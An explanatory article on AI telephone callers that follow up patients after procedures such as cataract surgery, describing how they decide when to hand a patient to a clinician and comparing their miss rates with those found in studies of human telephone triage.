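# When an AI Caller Should Hand a Patient to a Clinician, and How Missed Deterioration Can Be Found

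## What is an AI follow-up caller, and what is a hand-off?

An AI caller is software that talks with patients by telephone without a person speaking for it. Hospitals and clinics use AI callers to follow up patients after surgery, after discharge or during a long-term illness. The software asks about symptoms and decides whether to involve a clinician. That decision is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom. Passing the patient to a clinician is a hand-off, which many writers call escalation. If the AI caller doesn't hand off a patient who is getting worse, the patient may go without care until they ring someone or go to an emergency department.

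Automated follow-up is older than current AI. Geoghegan, Scarborough and colleagues (2021), in *Automated conversational agents for post-intervention follow-up*, reviewed ten studies of it. The earliest was a 2005 trial of a system that collected blood-pressure readings from 15 patients by telephone. Most of the systems used text instead of speech. In a comparison involving 270 orthopaedic patients, a voice system reached 92% of the patients it called, while staff reached 93%. The system saved about nine hours of staff time per 100 patients. None of the ten studies examined patient safety.

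### One call from start to finish

Dora, an AI caller from the Oxford company Ufonia, is a useful example because hospitals and researchers have described it in some detail. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use it to phone patients three or four weeks after a straightforward cataract operation, in which a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens.

The patient first gets a text message or letter with the date and time of the call and the number it will come from, according to Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust's *FAQs Dora the digital assistant for cataract patients*. If nobody answers, Dora redials several times within 30 minutes on any available numbers, leaves a voicemail, and tries again later that day or within a few days. Patients can also ring Dora themselves during a 48-hour window. The trust says the service is generally suitable for adults who speak English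 and have no significant cognitive or hearing impairment.

*AI-Enabled Postoperative Follow-up Calls*, from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS), describes a call in which the patient first gives a name and date of birth. Dora, the AI caller, then asks about redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across a person's sight). Flashes and new floaters can be early signs of a detached retina.

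*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest description of what happens to each answer. The team, which included Ufonia staff, tested a Dutch version, Dora-NL1. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, matches the reply to one of a set of meanings, such as "red eye" or "poor vision", and gives the match a confidence score. If the score falls below a preset threshold, Dora-NL1 asks the patient to repeat or rephrase, up to twice. Each symptom ends with one of four labels: absent, present without clinical significance, present with clinical significance, or inconclusive.

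The patient can then ask questions. Dora answers the common ones; at Maidstone, hospital staff contact the patient about anything more complex.

A fixed rule then turns the labels into an overall result. The system recommends no review if the result is "no clinical concerns" and a clinician's review if it is "potential clinical concerns". The designers set cautious thresholds. Dora-NL1 also defaulted to "potential clinical concerns" whenever it had incomplete information about a symptom or the patient asked something it could not answer, so a hand-off from Dora does not always mean that something is wrong with the eye.

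The result goes into a structured report for the care team. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a Pass or Fail recommendation, which clinicians review before deciding what to do next. The call ends with advice to the patient on which urgent symptoms to watch for and how to reach the hospital, a general practitioner or 111 (the NHS line for urgent problems that are not emergencies). Clinicians call this safety-netting. It is a useful precaution but not a hand-off, because the patient has to take the next step.

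### The parts, and where each decision is made

An AI follow-up caller has four parts. Speech recognition turns the patient's voice into text. A dialogue model interprets the text and chooses what to say next. A decision rule converts the patient's answers into a triage result, and speech output produces the voice the patient hears.

Before the caller can reply, the software also has to detect when the patient has finished talking. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, call current methods for this fragile, and mistakes usually cause an interruption or an awkward gap. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a paper from the American company Hippocratic AI, aim for a reply within about a second. They allow 150 to 300 milliseconds to detect the end of speech and transcribe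 it, roughly half a second for the language model to begin its answer, and 100 to 200 milliseconds to produce the first sound.

Every step after speech recognition depends on the transcript. Mukherjee and colleagues describe typical errors, such as "no" transcribed as "now" and "five" as "fine". Their system runs a second check on any reply that is transcribed as a single word. Many of the important replies in a symptom interview are that short.

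Dialogue models come in two main designs. For a scripted caller, designers write the questions and responses in advance and the software picks among them. Dora works this way in its current English-language NHS service. A generative caller uses a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce language from very large amounts of text. It composes each sentence during the call, so it can follow up on an unexpected remark or ask about a contradiction that no designer foresaw. Scripts are easier to check because they contain a finite number of possible utterances, while an LLM has no such list. Wanten and colleagues could therefore confirm that everything Dora-NL1 might say was correct in Dutch. They still could not check in advance everything patients might say. The system translated patients' Dutch replies into English before classifying them, and the researchers acknowledge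 that this could alter the meaning.

The dialogue model does not have to make the triage decision. Sevgi and colleagues are preparing a ten-language trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London in which an LLM will hold the conversation and a fixed rule will still decide between Pass and Fail. The rule keeps the last step predictable, but the LLM still affects the decision because the rule can use only what the LLM has asked and recorded.

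Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, divides the hand-off decision among more components. One model talks to the patient while more than thirty supervisor models check for specific problems, such as an overdose or a failed identity check, and some of them decide whether a high-risk case should go to a person. Separate software then carries out actions, including transferring the call. With this many models contributing, an auditor is likely to take longer to find the cause of a wrong result than with a fixed rule, where the auditor can look for the label that caused it.

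### How quickly a hand-off brings a clinician

Hand-offs differ mostly in how long the patient waits. Some symptoms, such as chest pain, are enough on their own to require a hand-off. Clinicians call these red flags, and the most serious ones should go to the emergency number, 999 in Britain or 911 in the United States. A live transfer connects the patient to a nurse or doctor during the same call. A same-day callback puts the patient on a list for a clinician to ring within hours, which might suit a surgical wound that has grown redder since yesterday. In a routine review, a clinician reads the report later and decides whether to ring, book a visit or leave things as they are.

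Adams and colleagues argue that the AI should automatically hand off life-threatening cases and cases in which it is uncertain to a clinician. These two kinds of cases need not be equally urgent. For example, a patient whose answer about floaters was inaudible can usually wait longer than one who describes sudden loss of vision.

Only a live transfer puts a clinician on the line before the AI leaves the call. If the AI directs a patient to 999, the patient still has to dial, and a callback or review happens only if a member of staff works through the list. A person supervising the call can also start a hand-off. In the protocol for an early British study of Dora, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, an ophthalmology research fellow supervised each conversation and could interrupt if the system failed or the patient struggled. An unsupervised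 AI caller has to detect these problems itself.

### Follow-up calls, lines that patients ring, and the scale of use

An AI follow-up caller phones a patient whose operation and its date are already in the hospital's records, and clinicians can list in advance the few complications worth asking about. Software that answers a clinic's phone has much less information when a call begins, and the person calling could need anything from parking directions to emergency care for a stroke.

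Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product for such lines, Amazon Connect Health, which can book appointments and take prescription requests. AWS told Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, that the product gives no clinical advice. Calls go to staff if they involve an urgent concern, a frustrated patient or a request for a person. The software must therefore still do some triage, such as noticing when a patient who called about a refill starts to describe breathlessness.

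Whether Dora or the patient placed a call doesn't always show whether it is a follow-up. A patient who rings Dora within the 48-hour window is still having a follow-up call. But NHS Hampshire and Isle of Wight's *You’ve just been referred for cataract surgery by your Optometrist or GP* describes calls that Dora makes within five days of a referral, to collect a medical history before any operation.

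Most figures on how widely AI callers are used come from the companies that sell them, and they tend to mix these kinds of call together. Hippocratic AI reports the largest figure. In November 2026, Jasmine Pennic's *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* repeated the company's count of more than 323 million patient conversations, up from 180 million on the company's page for the previous version, *Polaris 5.0*. In April, Mukherjee and colleagues cited more than 115 million "live patient–AI interactions" and, in the same abstract, deployment across more than 10 million "real patient calls". The gap may reflect different versions of the system or a broad definition of an interaction, but either way the 323 million figure is not a count of follow-up calls.

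Vocca, whose software answers phones for medical practices, claims to handle over a million patient calls a month across 15,000 practitioners, according to Fred Pennic's *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents* (2026). Less public information is available about Dora. Nine hospital trusts were using it in 2024, according to BBC News' *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care*. One current user, Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, performs up to 6,000 cataract operations a year.

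### Measuring the caller's decisions

Suppose an AI caller rings 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are deteriorating and need a clinician. These numbers are invented, but the caller's accuracy is close to what the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* gives for Dora, which is 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity.

| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller flags the patient | 18 | 147 | 165 |
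| Caller closes the call with no concern | 2 | 833 | 835 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all called patients who need a clinician, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the caller flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom the caller does not flag, here 833 of 980, or 85%.

The caller undertriaged the two sick patients it cleared, meaning that it rated them as less urgent than they were. The 147 false alarms are overtriage, the opposite error. The caller can also undertriage a patient it flags, for example by booking a routine review for someone who needs an ambulance, but a table with only two rows of decisions doesn't show this.

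A clinician who works through the 165 flags will find 18 patients who are deteriorating, about one in nine. The share is this low because deterioration is rare, so even a modest error rate among the 980 well patients produces 147 false flags. It does not mean the caller is badly built. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were deteriorating, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 180 true flags and 120 false ones, so three in five flags would be correct.

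The results for no-concern calls look far better. The caller was right in 833 of 835, or 99.8%, but it still missed a tenth of the sick patients. The percentage is high because nearly all the patients were well. A caller that missed half of the sick patients would still be right in 98.8% of its no-concern calls, and one that flagged nobody would be right in 98%.

The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the denominator. The same two missed patients are 10% of the sick patients, 0.24% of the no-concern calls or 0.2% of all calls, and a report could accurately give any of these figures. At the same rates, a million calls would include 2,000 missed patients.

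The arithmetic also assumes that we know which 20 patients were deteriorating. In a real study, researchers need a reference standard to establish this, meaning a judgement or outcome against which they score each decision. Wanten and colleagues used several: a clinician who listened to the recorded call, a separate telephone consultation and, at four weeks, an examination in the clinic. A clinician with only the recording can catch a symptom that the software misheard, but cannot detect inflammation that the patient did not feel.

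## How often do people doing telephone triage miss a seriously ill patient?

To judge whether an AI caller that misses one sick patient in ten is better or worse than a nurse, we need to know the nurse's miss rate on the same calls. Most of the evidence comes from out-of-hours services, which patients ring when their general practice is shut. A nurse, a doctor or a trained operator does the triage, usually with decision software.

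### Real callers and simulated callers

Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, pooled two decades of studies. They found that triage was safe for 97% of ordinary callers (ten studies, 4,934 patients) and 89% of callers with highly urgent problems (five studies, 1,266 patients). In another ten studies, people posing as high-risk patients rang the services, and triage was safe in only 46% of those calls, with individual studies ranging from 9% to 100%.

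"Safe" here means free of undertriage. The reviewers counted overtriage as safe, so a service that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 100%.

The 97% is high mainly because most callers are not seriously ill. One study in that group covered only calls that staff had not passed to a physician for confirmation, and found half of those decisions unsafe.

The gap between 89% and 46% is harder to explain, since both figures describe urgent patients. Huibers and colleagues point to how researchers score the calls. In simulated cases, the designers fix the right answer in advance, so any other answer counts as an error. With real patients, experts usually judge the call afterwards. By then, several decisions may look defensible, and a problem that sounded urgent often seems less so.

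*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), one of the ten simulation studies, shows another reason. Trained callers made 357 calls to 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, and no centre realised the calls were simulated. Six of the seven cases came in pairs that differed in a single fact, which the caller revealed only if asked. In one pair, a parent rang about a vomiting five-year-old. In the serious version, the child had fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head, but the parent mentioned this only if the triagist asked about a head injury.

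On average, triagists asked 21% of the questions that a panel of general practitioners (GPs) considered obligatory. They gave the right advice in at least 94% of calls about each harmless case. All the serious versions required a visit the same evening, but triagists told the caller to come in during 17 of 153 calls.

An expert listening to a similar call from a real parent would hear a calm conversation about a child with an upset stomach. The expert could fault the triagist for not asking about a fall, but would not know that there had been one. Studies of real callers therefore probably miss some undertriage. Simulations probably exaggerate it, because many real parents would mention the fall without being asked. Derkx and colleagues also left out cases that needed immediate care, so their result does not show how triagists handle an obvious emergency.

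A simulation with a broader mix of urgency gave a less alarming result. In *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives* (Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2007), five simulated patients rang triage nurses at four Dutch services. The nurses underestimated the urgency of 19% of 352 contacts, with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.95.

Undertriage does not always lead to harm. Huibers and colleagues note that patients who still feel unsafe often seek care again, and that most conditions worsen slowly enough to allow a correction.

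### What nurses add to decision software

Most triage nurses have help with their decisions. In the Netherlands, they use the Netherlands Triage System. The nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and answers a short set of questions, and the software proposes an urgency level. The nurse can overrule it, often after speaking to a supervising GP, so researchers can assess the software and the people separately.

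*Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* covers 2,023 people who called nine Dutch services between 2014 and 2016. Researchers listened again to the calls and obtained each patient's eventual diagnosis from their GP. In 285 callers (14%), the cause of the discomfort was an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack, or the unstable angina that can precede one) or another life-threatening condition. The researchers counted an urgency rating as high enough if it meant that someone would see the patient within an hour.

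On its own, the software rated 27% of the seriously ill callers too low (sensitivity 0.73, specificity 0.43). Nurses overruled it in 13.2% of calls, mostly to raise the urgency (11.0% of all calls). The final ratings had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.34.

The overruling gave an urgent rating to about 35 more seriously ill callers and about 140 more callers who did not need one. That is four extra false alarms for each extra patient caught, and the system was already sending most callers for urgent care. After the overruling, 41 of the 285 still had too low a rating. Thirty-six of them had a rating that called for a clinician within three hours, and two had only telephone advice.

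Overruling the software helped much less when people were short of breath. In *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to 1,833 adults who rang two Dutch centres in 2020 and 2021. Nurses and GPs changed the software's rating in 30% of these calls, more than twice as often as for chest discomfort, but they lowered it more often (325 calls) than they raised it (228). After their changes, sensitivity went from 0.56 to 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance, and specificity rose from 0.61 to 0.65.

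That left 140 of 305 callers with life-threatening conditions with too low an urgency rating. The pandemic may partly explain this. Severe Covid-19 was the most common serious diagnosis, and Spek and colleagues defined it as needing hospital admission or home oxygen within 24 hours, so some patients may have sounded fairly well when they called.

The two studies suggest that human review makes triage safer only when the reviewers tend to raise the urgency rating. A hospital that has nurses check an AI caller's ratings should therefore record whether the nurses raise or lower them.

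### Nurses, doctors and the calls they undertriage

Two Danish regions run their out-of-hours phone lines differently, which allows a direct comparison of professions. In the Central Denmark Region, GPs answer the calls without decision software. In the Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, nurses answer most calls and must use decision software, while doctors from various specialties take the rest.

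For *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) drew 1,294 recorded calls at random from the two services. A panel of 24 physicians scored the calls on a standard audit form, with beeps masking anything that revealed who had answered. The panel judged that GPs had undertriaged 7.3% of their calls to a clinically relevant degree, the other doctors 6.1% and the nurses 3.7%. Nurses overtriaged more often than GPs, in 9.1% of calls compared with 4.3%.

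Nurses also spent longer on the phone, averaging nearly five minutes compared with three for GPs. The panel rated the coverage of essential questions as poor in 28% of nurses' calls and 36% of GPs' calls. Graversen and colleagues could not tell whether the nurses did better because of their training, their software or the way their service was organised.

*Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, a follow-up study by Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, looked at riskier calls. Earlier research had linked unsafe triage to abdominal pain, chest pain, breathing difficulty, older patients and calls at night. The team chose 405 calls about abdominal pain in patients aged 30 or over, because the causes of such pain can range from a stomach ulcer to a heart attack. The panel found clinically relevant undertriage in 7.9% of these calls, compared with 5.5% of 806 randomly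 chosen calls.

The panel judged that 13.2% of abdominal-pain calls at night were undertriaged, about twice the rate during the day and evening. The rate was also higher for patients aged 60 or over than for younger ones (11.3% against 6.3%), but only 32 calls in the whole group were undertriaged, so this difference could be chance. Nurses were again about half as likely as GPs to undertriage, but nearly four times as likely to overtriage.

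The Danish panels judged decisions without knowing what happened to the patients, and for a long time few other studies tracked patient outcomes either. *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies of telephone triage with decision software. Only four reported hospital admissions, mostly as a secondary finding, and all four raised the possibility of undertriage. In one Australian study, among callers who went to an emergency department, 38% of those told to seek prompt care were admitted to hospital, compared with 37% of those given non-urgent advice.

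In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked 98,946 calls in north-west England to hospital records. The callers had first spoken to an NHS 111 operator without clinical training, who followed an algorithm. A clinician, usually a nurse, then assessed them again by phone.

Hospitals admitted 7,931 of these patients within 24 hours. The clinicians had rated 18.6% of those admitted as able to wait more than six hours. Calls about this 18.6% made up only 1.5% of all calls, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

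At the same six-hour cut-off, the operators had rated only about 6% of the admitted patients too low. This figure understates their misses, because callers whom an operator had already sent elsewhere or told to look after themselves mostly did not reach the second assessment. The operators were also far more cautious than the clinicians. They judged that 70,428 callers needed care within two hours, while the clinicians judged that 19,984 did.

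Potential undertriage varied more with who took the call than with anything recorded about the patient. Across the middle 95% of clinicians, the odds of potentially undertriaging a patient who later needed admission varied about sixteenfold. The odds were also higher for calls shorter than five minutes and, as in the Danish study, for calls between midnight and 6 am.

Reviews of nurse triage as a whole are more reassuring. *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* (2026) reports no apparent rise in deaths or hospital admissions where services have good protocols and decision support. But most of the evidence is observational, and Huibers and colleagues had warned that studies of adverse events were often too small to detect a difference.

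### How the reference standard changes the error rate

The two published undertriage rates for the Copenhagen helpline differ about a hundredfold. Graversen's panel listened to the nurses' calls and found a rate of 3.7%. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) reports a rate of 0.04%, or 327 of 937,056 calls, based on a search of linked records from an earlier year.

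The record search included a call only if the helpline had offered no visit, appointment or admission, the caller rang the emergency number within two hours, and an ambulance took the patient to a hospital that admitted them. It would exclude someone who got worse after three hours, travelled by car or died at home. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this definition may be too strict to measure undertriage. They used it mainly to find recordings of clear failures. Of the 31 recordings they analysed, 21 met their standard for good communication. One was from an elderly woman with severe abdominal pain and audibly laboured breathing. The call handler suggested two paracetamol tablets and a rest. When she later rang for an ambulance, the dispatcher classed her problem as chest pain.

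Expert listeners can judge a decision on what the triagist knew at the time, which seems fair to the triagist, but the error rate they find depends heavily on their threshold for undertriage. If Graversen's panel had counted mild undertriage too, the nurses' rate would have been 10.3% and the GPs' 17.8%. Panel members also tended to score colleagues from their own service more favourably, although the nurses still did better than the GPs after the researchers adjusted for this.

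A final diagnosis shows whether the patient was ill, regardless of what was said on the phone. But judging triage by the diagnosis also counts illnesses that no telephone conversation could have revealed as the triagist's misses. This method also requires medical records, and the chest-discomfort study could not obtain a diagnosis for another 972 callers, although they resembled the callers it included.

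Later hospital use is the easiest standard to apply to large numbers of calls, but it can count too many misses or too few. Among the potentially undertriaged patients whom English hospitals admitted, 63% went home within a day, and a few of those had come in for planned treatment. Others may have got worse after the call and gone to hospital because the nurse had told them to if that happened. They count as misses even though the safety-netting worked. Emergency department visits are a weaker sign still, because people go for their own reasons. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, analysed 3.6 million calls and found that 11% of patients advised to look after themselves or see a GP went to an emergency department instead.

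Results also depend on how long a study follows patients after the call. Sexton's team counted admissions within 24 hours of the call. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* (2026), which gives an undertriage rate of 4.9%, tracked emergency visits for 72 hours. A longer window catches more slow deteriorations but also more illnesses that began after the call.

Published rates for software vary for the same reasons. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, reports undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The reviewers suggest that the lowest rate may result from a definition that counted only harm.

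### A fair human benchmark for an AI caller

Everyone who rings an out-of-hours line has a problem they thought was worth a call, whereas most patients an AI follow-up caller rings are well, and many have nothing to report. Two studies come closer to follow-up calling than the rest.

Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire and the surrounding area during the first wave of the pandemic. Within 30 days, 3% had died or needed organ support. The service had advised an ambulance or urgent assessment for 74.2% of these patients, and had advised neither for 61.5% of the other callers. Among those who died or needed organ support, the odds of being rated too low on the first call were four times as high for people with three or more contacts as for people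 with one.

The other study is small, but it concerns actual follow-up calls made by people. In *Reliability and validity of using telephone calls for post-discharge surveillance*, interviewers at a Tanzanian hospital phoned women after a caesarean section and asked about signs of wound infection. A clinician examined 202 of the women within 48 hours of a call and found 25 infections. The calls had detected 18 of these (72%), with no false alarms. With so few infections, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. The seven missed infections included all three of the deeper, more dangerous ones.

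| Calls | Share who were ill | Ill patients rated too low or missed | Share ill among those rated low or cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest discomfort, Netherlands | 14% | 14% | 6% |
| Shortness of breath, Netherlands | 17% | 46% | 12% |
| Suspected Covid-19, England | 3% | 26% | 1.3% |
| Follow-up after caesarean, Tanzania | 5% of calls | 28% | 1.5% of calls |

The last column is a poor benchmark because it mostly reflects the base rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 calls. Covid-19 triage missed a larger share of sick patients than chest-discomfort triage did, but the callers who were reassured in Covid-19 triage were at much lower risk.

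Sensitivity is a better basis for comparison. On this evidence, people doing telephone triage catch roughly three-quarters of seriously ill patients, with results ranging from about half to 86%. Staff who see the patient in person do not necessarily do better. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025), they undertriaged a third of 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack.

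A nurse making follow-up calls might do better or worse than three-quarters. The nurse knows which operation the patient had and which few complications to ask about. But a patient who has not rung anyone may not have noticed a problem or may not think it matters, and the deep infections in Tanzania suggest such cases are easy to miss.

Specificity measured on out-of-hours lines should not apply to AI callers at all. Two-thirds of the Dutch callers with chest discomfort but no dangerous illness got an urgent rating, which is understandable when every caller has chest discomfort. An AI caller that flagged two-thirds of healthy patients after cataract surgery would not reduce anyone's workload.

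The fairest test would randomly assign similar patients to a nurse or an AI caller, with the same questions at the same point in recovery. Researchers would then score both against an examination or outcome that neither had influenced, and compare the share of ill patients each caught when both flagged about the same number of people. The test would need many nurses because individual clinicians differ so much. Few patients would be seriously ill even then, so researchers could use simulated patients with a hidden fact, like the child with the bump on his head, to test both on serious cases.

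Many hospitals, however, may not have nurses to make these calls. Where the alternative to an AI caller is no call, the AI should also be compared with leaving patients to notice for themselves that something is wrong.

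## How did AI callers compare with clinicians in clinical studies?

Two studies, one British and one Dutch, scored the decisions of Dora, an AI caller, against those of clinicians. Dora rang every patient, and clinicians judged the same patients separately, in some cases by listening to the same call. Neither study randomly assigned patients to Dora or a nurse. Other studies of AI callers mostly measured whether patients picked up the phone or whether their health improved, which doesn't show how often the caller missed someone who was getting worse.

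### Dora and an ophthalmologist on the same call

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version, Dora R1, at two NHS trusts in London and Oxford. Dora called 202 patients, on average 29 days after a routine cataract operation. One ophthalmologist for each city listened to the calls live and could take over if necessary. Without seeing Dora's decision, the ophthalmologist decided whether to discharge the patient or recommend a review.

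Seven calls were incomplete, which left 195 for the comparison.

| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 | 117 |
| Total | 64 | 131 | 195 |

The ophthalmologists recommended a review for 64 patients, and Dora flagged 60 of them, a sensitivity of 94% (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%). They would have discharged 131, and Dora cleared 113 of them, a specificity of 86% (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%). A confidence interval is a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

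Dora and the ophthalmologists agreed on 173 of the 195 patients (89%). If both had flagged patients at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 53%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76.

The ophthalmologists wanted a review for a third of the patients, but only about 5% of cataract operations lead to a postoperative complication, according to the national audit that Meinert and colleagues cite. The 94% is therefore not the share of complications that Dora caught. Most of the 64 patients needed only a phone conversation with a clinician. Twenty-three needed an appointment, and 21 needed a change in their treatment.

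A clinician rang the four patients whom Dora missed, and none needed further review, so Dora had flagged all 23 patients who needed an appointment. By that measure its sensitivity was 100% rather than 94%, but with only 23 patients the true figure could be as low as 85%. The measure also leaves out problems that neither Dora nor the ophthalmologist suspected. Of the 117 patients whom Dora cleared, 11 later had an unexpected change in treatment, and the ophthalmologist had cleared all 11 as well.

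The ophthalmologist normally heard only Dora's questions and the patient's answers to them. The comparison therefore tests how well Dora interpreted the answers, but is weak evidence of whether it asked the right questions. A doctor leading the conversation might have asked more when an answer was vague. Experts who review recordings of nurse triage likewise hear only the answers to the questions the nurse asked.

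Meinert and colleagues report that Dora missed seven symptoms in 948 assessments of individual symptoms, or 0.7%. Most patients had no symptoms, and the published sensitivities imply that the ophthalmologists counted only 62 symptoms as present, so Dora missed about 11% of them. It missed 4 of the 12 vision problems, and the other three misses were new floaters.

These figures also exclude answers that either Dora or the ophthalmologists could not hear or understand. Across the five symptoms, Dora had 47 missing answers and the ophthalmologists had 10.

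### Three standards for the Dutch calls

The Dutch study is smaller, but it shows how much the result depends on the reference standard. Wanten and colleagues analysed data from 105 patients in Maastricht, whom Dora-NL1 called one week and four weeks after surgery. As part of the patients' usual care, a clinician also phoned them in the first week with a standard set of questions, and they had an eye examination at the clinic in the fourth week, within 24 hours of Dora's call. A clinician who knew neither Dora's decisions nor the results of usual care listened to recordings of the Dora calls.

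The table compares the British result with three of the Dutch ones. Wanten and colleagues report the results for the recordings as percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Reference standard | Patients | Needed review by that standard | Dora's flags | Dora's flags among those who needed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: ophthalmologist listening live | 195 | 64 | 78 | 60 of 64 |
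| Netherlands, week 1: clinician hearing the recording | 100 | 44 | 56 | 44 of 44 |
| Netherlands, week 1: separate call by a clinician | 87 | 1 | 51 | 1 of 1 |
| Netherlands, week 4: clinician hearing the recording | 98 | 31 | 44 | 29 of 31 |

Dora-NL1 had a sensitivity of 100% against the clinicians' own calls, but this was based on a single patient, and the confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. Dora flagged 51 of the 87 patients, so choosing 51 at random would have included that one patient 59% of the time. Kappa was 0.02, meaning that Dora and the clinicians agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when almost everyone is well, so this doesn't prove that Dora was flagging patients at random, but the comparison can't show that it did better than chance.

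The study does give a useful estimate of how often Dora raises false alarms. Dora flagged 50 of the 86 patients in whom the clinicians found no concern, a specificity of 42%. Clinicians relying on Dora would have had to call back 51 patients and could have skipped the other 36. Wanten and colleagues present this as a saving of about four calls in ten, and attribute the false alarms partly to the system's cautious design.

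The two week-1 standards differed from each other far more than Dora differed from the clinician who listened to the recordings. That clinician wanted a review for 44 of 100 patients, while the clinicians who spoke to largely the same patients found one concern among 87. Dora's flags were therefore correct 79% of the time by the first standard and 2% by the second.

A likely reason is that someone on the phone can ask whether a floater was there before the operation, or whether the pain has already gone. The clinicians who called were also looking for a reason to change the patient's care, which is a stricter test than looking for a potential concern. In the British callbacks, too, a conversation was enough for most of the patients whom the listening ophthalmologist had flagged.

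At week 4, the eye examination led to unexpected changes in care for four patients whom Dora had not identified, three of whom had no symptoms to report. Wanten and colleagues give this as 4.1% of everyone who completed the call. We can't calculate Dora's sensitivity because the paper does not give the total number of patients who had such a change, including those Dora flagged.

### Which patients and complications the Dora studies covered

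Meinert and colleagues found 767 suitable patients and recruited 225, or 29%. Among those they did not recruit, 111 did not answer the researchers' call, 28 had hearing problems, 22 had language difficulties, 10 had cognitive problems and 23 were unwell. They also excluded 12 recruits who did not answer Dora's call. The results therefore come from people who could manage a phone call and were willing to talk to a machine.

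How much the study's exclusions matter depends on which patients a hospital has the AI call. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust sets similar limits on language, hearing and cognition, so the exclusions are fairly realistic for its patients. A hospital that called everyone on its surgical list should expect more misunderstandings than the study found.

The Dutch team recruited a larger share of its suitable patients, 111 of 168. Some who declined expected to have difficulty with the call, and others strongly opposed digital healthcare.

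Performance may also vary between hospitals. Dora cleared 80 of 114 patients in Oxford but only 37 of 81 in London. The London patients were more ethnically diverse, and the hospitals followed different routines after surgery. Either difference could have affected the result, as could differences in accent or in how well the patients' eyes had healed.

The British study included no cases of endophthalmitis (an infection inside the eye) or retinal detachment, so it provides no direct evidence on whether Dora would catch either one. Both can cause blindness and are among the main reasons for follow-up calls. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge the lack of evidence and say that hospitals need high confidence that Dora would catch these conditions before they use it in practice.

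Simulated patients could fill part of this gap. Before the Dutch trial, a bilingual clinician acted out 12 scripted scenarios in both English and Dutch, including the most severe outcomes of cataract surgery. The care decisions were 91.7% accurate, or 11 of 12. But the test was meant to check that the two language versions behaved alike, and a clinician reading a script speaks more clearly than a worried patient.

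Both studies had authors from Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Public bodies funded the British study, and university researchers did its statistical analysis. Two of its authors worked for Ufonia at the time, one as a director and shareholder. The two ophthalmologists who set the reference standard joined the company after the study ended. They made their decisions without seeing Dora's, which limits how much any bias toward the product could have affected the comparison. They also compiled the clinical data on what happened to the patients afterwards.

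A second ophthalmologist on each call would have helped with this, and would also have shown how often two ophthalmologists disagree about the same calls. Dora's assessments differed from the ophthalmologists' for 22 patients, and without that rate we can't say whether 22 is a lot.

The 94% figure was also measured on 2021 software. Ufonia kept the algorithm fixed during the study but has since changed it, including the question about vision, so current versions may perform better or worse.

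*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* rates the British study as the strongest clinical evidence for AI in follow-up after cataract surgery. The paper concludes that AI calls may replace selected routine contacts for the kinds of patients researchers have studied, but are not a general substitute for postoperative care.

Dora's 94% is not directly comparable with the roughly three-quarters of seriously ill patients whom people catch in telephone triage. Dora's result was judged against a doctor's opinion of the same conversation, which is an easier standard to match than the diagnoses, hospital records or simulated patients with a known problem used for most of the human figures.

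### AI callers outside eye surgery

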